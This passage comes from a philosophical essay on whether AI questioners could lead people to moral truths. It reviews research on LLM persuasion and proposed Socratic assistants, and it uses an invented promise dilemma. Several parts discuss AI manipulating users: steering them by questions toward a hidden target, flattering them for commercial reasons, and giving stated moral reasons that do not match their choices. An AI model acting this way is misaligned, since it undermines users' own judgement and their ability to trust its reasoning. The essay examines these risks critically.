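Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan to judge two of the trolley cases, then had ChatGPT argue against their answers. After reading the counterargument, 32% reversed their judgement about diverting the trolley and 37% reversed their judgement about pushing the man.

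Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, and Tamura and colleagues had no group that judged the cases twice without a counterargument. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) gives a rough idea of how many. When 241 people judged six dilemmas three times, about a week apart, 11% switched sides on the pushing case between the first two rounds, and 20% switched on a case about diverting poisonous gas. The figures for ChatGPT are well above these, which suggests its arguments did change some minds, although the two studies used different kinds of people and different scales.

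People who changed their minds tended to have been less sure of their first answer. On the pushing case, older people with lower scores on tests of mental ability were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's position. If these changes came from understanding an argument, one might expect people with higher scores to change more often, since following an argument takes some of the same abilities. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these participants let the chatbot do some of their thinking, which fits better than the possibility that they had more to gain from hearing another view.

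### Are questions more persuasive than arguments?

The largest comparison of persuasion methods concerns politics, where many issues are partly moral. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 AI models. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, including deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out people's own views and experiences before trying to persuade them.

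Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by about 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and telling it to use deep canvassing moved them less. Telling it to provide facts and evidence moved them most, by 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

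These results do not show that questions are worse at producing recognition, because a questioner who leaves people free to judge for themselves may well change fewer minds than one who overwhelms them with facts they cannot check. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes an experiment comparing a chatbot that debates to win with one that discusses an issue and asks what it is missing. But the experiment is mainly about how people feel towards the other political side, not whether they understand its reasons.

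Persuasion can also move people away from or toward conspiracy theories, whose claims they can check against the facts. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth among 2,190 people who held one, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites later findings that AI can persuade people to adopt such beliefs. The paper finds AI more persuasive than human persuaders, including four world debating champions. The better persuader need not know more about the subject. Gorgias, for example, could persuade patients when their doctors could not.

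### Which tests of recognition have researchers tried?

Each of the six tests for telling whether Eleanor has recognized a truth or only agreed to it has some counterpart in these experiments, except the first:

| Test | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The view survives rewording | None: researchers who measured views again repeated the same questions | The same question in different words after a change of view |
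| The person can explain it | McHugh and colleagues looked for unprompted reasons | Reasons for a view that questioning has just changed |
| It carries over to new cases | Lyu and colleagues used 11 new policies | New cases in which the reason for the view does not apply |
| It survives an opposing questioner | In Tamura and colleagues' study, about a third of first judgements did not | An attempt to reverse a view that questioning has just produced |
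| It does not rest on authority | In the surgeon experiments, nobody told people what to think | Asking again after telling people that the chatbot's side was chosen at random |
| The method does not work equally well for the opposite view | Lyu and colleagues' chatbots moved people in opposite directions | The same comparison with chatbots that only ask questions |

None of these experiments applied all six tests to the same people. Most also report averages, which can hide large differences between individuals. When Teng and colleagues' chatbot raised ratings by 1.2 points, a few students may have noticed a harm they had overlooked while others just went along with the chatbot. In the geometry experiment, a new problem separated two such groups. To do the same here, researchers would need a new moral case that people could judge correctly only if they had grasped the reason, and they would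 first have to agree on the correct judgement.

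## Could an AI lead people by questions to recognize moral truths?

Teng and colleagues gave students in Hong Kong a chatbot that asked questions to move the students' ratings in a predetermined direction. Some philosophers instead want to build an AI that questions people to help them reason better about moral problems, whatever they conclude.

### A Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefer such a questioner to an AI that would make people's moral decisions for them, or one that would learn their values and recommend actions based on them. Lara and Deckers object that people can follow such recommendations without understanding them, so they would judge no better than before if the machine broke down. People would also have little reason to question the values they started with.

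A Socratic assistant would let the user speak first and decide last. Suppose a man says that he may exaggerate an insurance claim because it hurts nobody. On Lara and Deckers's design, the assistant could do six things:

- Check the facts, by asking whether false claims raise other customers' premiums.
- Ask what he means by "hurts", and whether losing money counts.
- Look for contradictions, for instance with his complaint last week about a colleague who padded her expenses.
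- Tell him what the main ethical theories imply, and whether most people would disagree with him.
- Warn him, using sensors, that he is too tired or hungry to decide well.
- Advise him on how to carry out his decision.

Lara and Deckers borrow Plato's image of the midwife but not his theory of recollection. For them, a user forms a good moral judgement by applying standards of evidence, logic and ethics to his own beliefs, and they do not expect the questions to uncover a truth hidden in him. The assistant would therefore share the main weakness of the elenchus. Once the man sees the contradiction, he may withdraw his claim or decide that his colleague did nothing wrong.

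*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara 2021) describes an assistant, SocrAI, that is neutral about what is good or right. It would insist only on consistency, clear concepts and respect for the facts. This might just train sophists, who argue better for whatever they already wanted. Lara replies that many popular moral positions would fail even these standards, though several rival ones may pass. Philon's view that Athenians may enslave foreigners might also pass.

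One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions would even make things easier for Philon. Their assistant would ask people whether they know that one of their values is uncommon. The question is meant only to make people think more carefully, but in Athens the assistant would have asked it of critics of slavery and not of Philon, whose view was common.

Virtual reality, which Lara adds to the design, is more promising for someone like Philon. It would put users in another person's position to help them better imagine what that person thinks and feels. This might give Philon something his upbringing left out, though he could learn from a simulation of a slave's life only what its designers knew about slavery.

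### Showing and telling

A man can tell his friend that it is raining, or he can point at the window. She learns the same thing either way, but if he points, she does not have to rely on his word. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai use this example to argue that moral advisers should inspire people rather than command them. An "authority machine" would tell users what is right and expect them to accept it. An "inspiration machine" would draw their attention to something and let them see it for themselves.

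Landes and colleagues agree with Hills that only people who see the reasons for themselves can judge new cases. They also take up the philosopher Iskra Fileva's argument that people who always defer on moral questions leave it to others to notice when the community's authorities are wrong.

Using questions is not enough to make a machine inspiring. Landes and colleagues point out that asking a diner whether she is sure she wants the steak can be a way of telling her not to order it. A statement can also make her think. If the machine says that steak is right because it will give her the most pleasure, she may notice that pleasure was her only reason. Whether the machine inspires her depends on whether she treats its words as something to think about. Landes and colleagues are therefore too quick to conclude that Lara and Deckers's assistant avoids deference because it works through dialogue.

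Users also need some reason to take the questions seriously. In another of their examples, a scientist ignores a colleague who always jokes that her statistics are wrong, but she checks them when a trained statistician asks whether she ran the right tests. An AI needs some of the statistician's standing, or people will not bother to answer it properly, but that standing also gives them a reason to defer to it. The scientist does not have to defer, because she can open her file and find the mistake herself, but someone who hears a good moral question often has nothing comparable to check.

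### A record of what people have said

A written record would at least show people what they had agreed to. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, describes a program that keeps one. It works as follows:

1. The person makes a claim, and the program records it as a commitment. If he rejects a statement, the program records a denial.
2. A language model looks for "tensions", which are sets of commitments and denials that he cannot reasonably hold together.
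3. He retracts something, refines a statement so that the conflict disappears, or contests the tension by arguing that there is no conflict.
4. If he retracts or refines, the program records that the original statements conflict. If he contests the tension, the program drops it.

Allen writes a person's position as [*C* : *D*], with commitments on the left and denials on the right. Charmides' position would be [temperance is quietness, temperance is always fine : quietness is always fine]. If he accepted the tension, the record would show only that he could not hold this position, as on Benson's reading of the elenchus. Charmides would have benefited more from the chance to contest the tension, because he might have noticed the change of wording when he reread his answers.

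Allen designed the program to turn experts' knowledge into a form computers can use, and he did not test it on moral questions. He tried it with one expert, who had helped write a technical standard for recording where data come from. Starting from a 350-word passage of the standard, the program listed ten commitments and raised seven challenges. Six of the challenges matched issues the standard's designers had faced. The expert retracted one later commitment after remembering what another document said, which is recollection in the ordinary sense.

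This shows that a language model can find real tensions in a person's position. But the expert already knew about them, so the trial does not show that the program can lead anyone to discover something. Allen also points out that people can reject a false tension but will not notice one the model misses. This would be a serious problem in ethics, because a model that had learned from a society of slave owners might never point out the conflict in Philon's beliefs about beating slaves.

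### When is a changed view still one's own?

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that a view you reach under questioning can really be your own, no matter who asked the questions. Suppose you believe that knowledge is justified true belief, and someone asks you about a person who reads the time from a stopped watch that happens to be right. She has a justified true belief about the time, but most people say that she does not know it. If you agree and drop your definition, you have changed your mind by your own standards, whether you thought of the example yourself or read it in Bertrand Russell.

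Koralus judges a question by whether it helps people towards "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for asking. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if they would keep it no matter which further questions they considered from an appropriate range. They do not have to consider all of these questions, which would take forever, but they must be willing to respond when one comes up.

Koralus warns that questions can also manipulate people. Imagine a man in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after long thought. A delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today. He worries about missing out and orders that instead. But he would change his mind if he were then asked, for example, whether he cares how popular his dinner is.

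This is a better standard than how confident people feel. Somebody has to decide which questions are appropriate, though. Koralus admits that nobody can settle this completely, and he relies on communities of truth-seekers to develop a shared sense of what people ought to consider. But a community of slave owners might never think to ask what slaves want.

People can also hold a view that is their own but false, since Koralus accepts that a philosophy tutor and her student may both reach equilibrium and still disagree. He explains how an AI could change people's moral views without taking over their judgement, but not how it could lead them to the truth.

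### Do models know what to ask?

Koralus wants AI to work like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's own view guides which questions she raises, but she lets her students reach different answers from hers, and they may never find out what she thinks. To do this, an AI needs to know which considerations matter.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that models are good at identifying the considerations that matter in a moral dilemma. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. When three leading models discussed 100 of the dilemmas, they scored between 68% and 72% against these checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own checklists, these covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. Even the checklists from four small models covered between 81% and 86%.

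The models' checklists also included points that the philosophers had left out. Across eleven models and another set of 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 only in a philosopher's. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. On harms and benefits, the two sides were about even.

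Writing a checklist is close to what a Socratic assistant has to do, since each point can become a question. But a list does not show how much each point should count, and Zhu and Lazar relied on other models for the scoring. They also warn that a model can do well on tidy dilemmas and badly in messier situations. In one study they cite, irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

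In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. Other models sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for people. The models reasoned at much the same level whether the dilemma was about a trolley or stolen food. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" because they think the models have learned to sound morally mature without being so.

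These results are weak evidence for that conclusion. A person with firm principles might appeal to them in every dilemma, and a six-point scale cannot show whether she applied them with care. It is more worrying that some models gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. People who ask such a model for advice cannot assume that its stated reasons produced the advice. The mismatch was smallest in the largest reasoning models. Newer models have since overtaken the models tested in both studies.

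### One promise and two sets of questions

Here is an invented example. Nadia has promised to help her neighbour Tomas move house on Saturday. On Thursday her sister, who has just gone through a break-up, asks her to come for the weekend. Nadia cannot decide what to do, so she talks to an AI that aims to convince her that she must keep this promise. It asks her five questions:

1. Did Tomas stop looking for other help because he was counting on her? She says he did.
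2. Would she feel wronged if he let her down two days before she moved? She would.
3. Are promises worth much if people keep them only when nothing else comes up? She thinks not.
4. Could she visit her sister on Sunday instead? Probably.
5. So must she keep this promise? She says that she must.

Now suppose that the AI had aims to convince her of the opposite:

1. If Tomas's sister were unhappy, would Nadia want him to go to her, even if he had promised to help Nadia? She would.
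2. Does a promise to carry boxes bind her whatever happens? No.
3. Would she regret staying if her sister had a terrible weekend alone? Yes.
4. Could Tomas hire someone if Nadia paid? Probably.
5. So is she free to break this promise? She says that she is.

Only Nadia's final answers contradict each other. She can sincerely give all the others, because a promise can be binding despite minor inconveniences without being binding in every circumstance. Neither set of questions contains a falsehood, but each leaves out what the other brings up. Both leave out the most important question, how badly off her sister is. Nadia should probably keep her promise if her sister would just like company, but she should go if her sister is not safe alone.

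Changing the case would be a more useful test of whether Nadia had understood anything than asking her to explain her answer, which she could do by repeating the reasons that either set of questions gave her. Suppose she has decided to help Tomas, then learns that he has found four other helpers, though he has not released her from her promise. If she had grasped why it mattered that he was counting on her, she will think that her promise now weighs less. If she was only following the AI, she may just repeat that promises are promises.

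She could also answer the opposing questions. If she understands the problem, she can combine both sets of answers and may realize that she needs to find out more about her sister. If she was just going along with the questions, she will probably switch sides and defend her new answer just as fluently.

Another test is to tell her that a coin toss decided which side the AI took. That gives her good reason to want to hear the other side, but Tomas is still counting on her. If she gives up her view without thinking about Tomas again, the view probably rested on the AI's authority.

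Researchers could use the two sets of questions to estimate how often people's answers depend on which way the AI leads them. Suppose they randomly assign a large number of people to one set or the other, and 80% of each group end up with the answer the AI was aiming for. Then about 20% of people would resist the questions for keeping the promise, and about 20% would resist those for breaking it. Together, these people make up at most about 40% of the total, so at least about 60% would follow the AI in either direction. Some of them may have understood the considerations it raised, but their answers still depended on which questions they heard.

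### How would an AI differ from Socrates?

Socrates often had a target answer too. He knew how to double the square, and he told Polus his view of injustice before arguing for it, so Polus knew where the questions were leading. The chatbot in Hong Kong hid where its questions were leading. An AI could instead state its view at the start and offer the best questions supporting the other side. Making it neutral, as Lara suggests, would not solve the problem, because it would still have to choose what to ask.

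Socrates also adapted to the people he questioned. He asked the young Charmides about wrestling and playing the lyre, and he asked the general Laches about soldiers. But he often had an audience that could compare how he treated different people. Conversations with an AI are usually private, and the AI may know far more about each user. Koralus points out that when everyone gets a different message, the public has a harder time noticing and objecting.

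He proposes that people own and control their assistants, with strong privacy protection. This makes it harder for companies and governments to interfere, but it also hides the conversations from outside critics. Testers could pose as users with different opinions and compare the questions they get.

An AI may not believe anything it says, whereas Socrates usually seems to have meant his conclusions. This matters less when people can check what it says. Landes and colleagues imagine a scientist whose colleague makes his usual joke about her statistics, and who realizes that this time she really has made a mistake. He did not believe what he said, but she could check it. Koralus, however, thinks that an AI can help people seek the truth only if it is seeking the truth itself. That is more plausible for a long conversation, in which a careless or dishonest questioner can keep steering people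 away from what matters. Lara would let users stop at any point and ask where the assistant got its information, which would help them check more of it.

A bigger difference between Socrates and an AI is the incentive to flatter. Socrates teased Euthyphro by praising his wisdom, but he took no fees and did not mind making people angry. In the *Gorgias* he compares rhetoric to cookery, which pleases people without doing them good. A company that sells an AI wants its customers to come back. Lara and Deckers suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its personality resembled theirs. Lara later warned against having an assistant imitate users' emotions, because users might become dependent on it or easier to manipulate.

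His later view is safer, but customers may prefer an assistant that flatters them. Koralus wants assistants to compete in an open market, partly on how well they match the user's personality. Developers could instead judge an assistant by how well its users handle new moral problems without it.

An AI differs from Socrates most in how many people it can question. Lara counts its ability to talk to people at any hour and in many languages as an advantage. But when Socrates misled Charmides, other Athenians could still correct the boy. If one AI questions millions of people and always overlooks the same consideration, a whole society may overlook it. These people's agreement would also be weak evidence that they were right, since they had all answered the same questions. Koralus therefore wants many assistants under separate control. This would help only if the assistants were different enough,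 and models that learn from the same data may overlook the same things.

### What if the AI is a better moral judge than we are?

Lara and Deckers doubt that a computer could ever make real moral judgements, because they think this takes emotional sensitivity. Even if one could, they argue, people should not simply obey it. People who cannot tell right from wrong would be following the machine on blind faith, and those who can may weaken that ability by relying on it.

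This leaves out people who could not find an answer by themselves but could check one. Questions are well suited to helping them. Landes and colleagues cite evidence that professional players of the board game Go improved after seeing how AI programs play. But Go players can test a new idea by whether they win. Landes and colleagues also accept that people's patience, knowledge and abilities limit what they can learn by inspiration.

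How much people could check would depend on why the AI judged better than they did. It might notice more. If it asked Nadia whether her sister had stopped answering messages, she could look at her phone and see for herself why this mattered. It might also be better at spotting contradictions, which she could check one at a time. But if its argument had hundreds of steps, she might not be able to keep them all in mind, and she would then have to trust that no word had changed meaning partway through.

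She would have to take more on trust if the AI were better than she is at weighing considerations. Questions can show her that Tomas's plans and her sister's distress both matter, but she may still be unable to see which matters more. She would also have to trust that the AI had not left out anything important. Another AI could look for omissions if it did not share the first one's blind spots.

Questioning would help least if people's basic moral convictions were wrong. Suppose an AI realized that some beings whom everyone ignores deserve moral concern. As with Philon, the AI might find no contradiction in their beliefs to expose. It could describe new cases or let people experience life from another point of view, and their reactions might change. But they could not tell from the change alone whether they had seen something true or the AI had manipulated them.

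If people had often come to understand the AI's surprising judgements later, they would have some reason to give more weight to those they did not yet understand. But this evidence would come only from cases people could eventually check, and the AI might be less reliable about the rest. It might also just be good at making people feel they had understood.

It could still be sensible to take the AI's word, as Sliwa thinks it can be sensible to trust a friend with better judgement. People who did so would have at best a true opinion, and a well-designed AI would make clear what they had checked and what they had not. Nadia, for example, could see for herself why Tomas and her sister both had a claim on her, and know that she was trusting the AI about whose claim was stronger.
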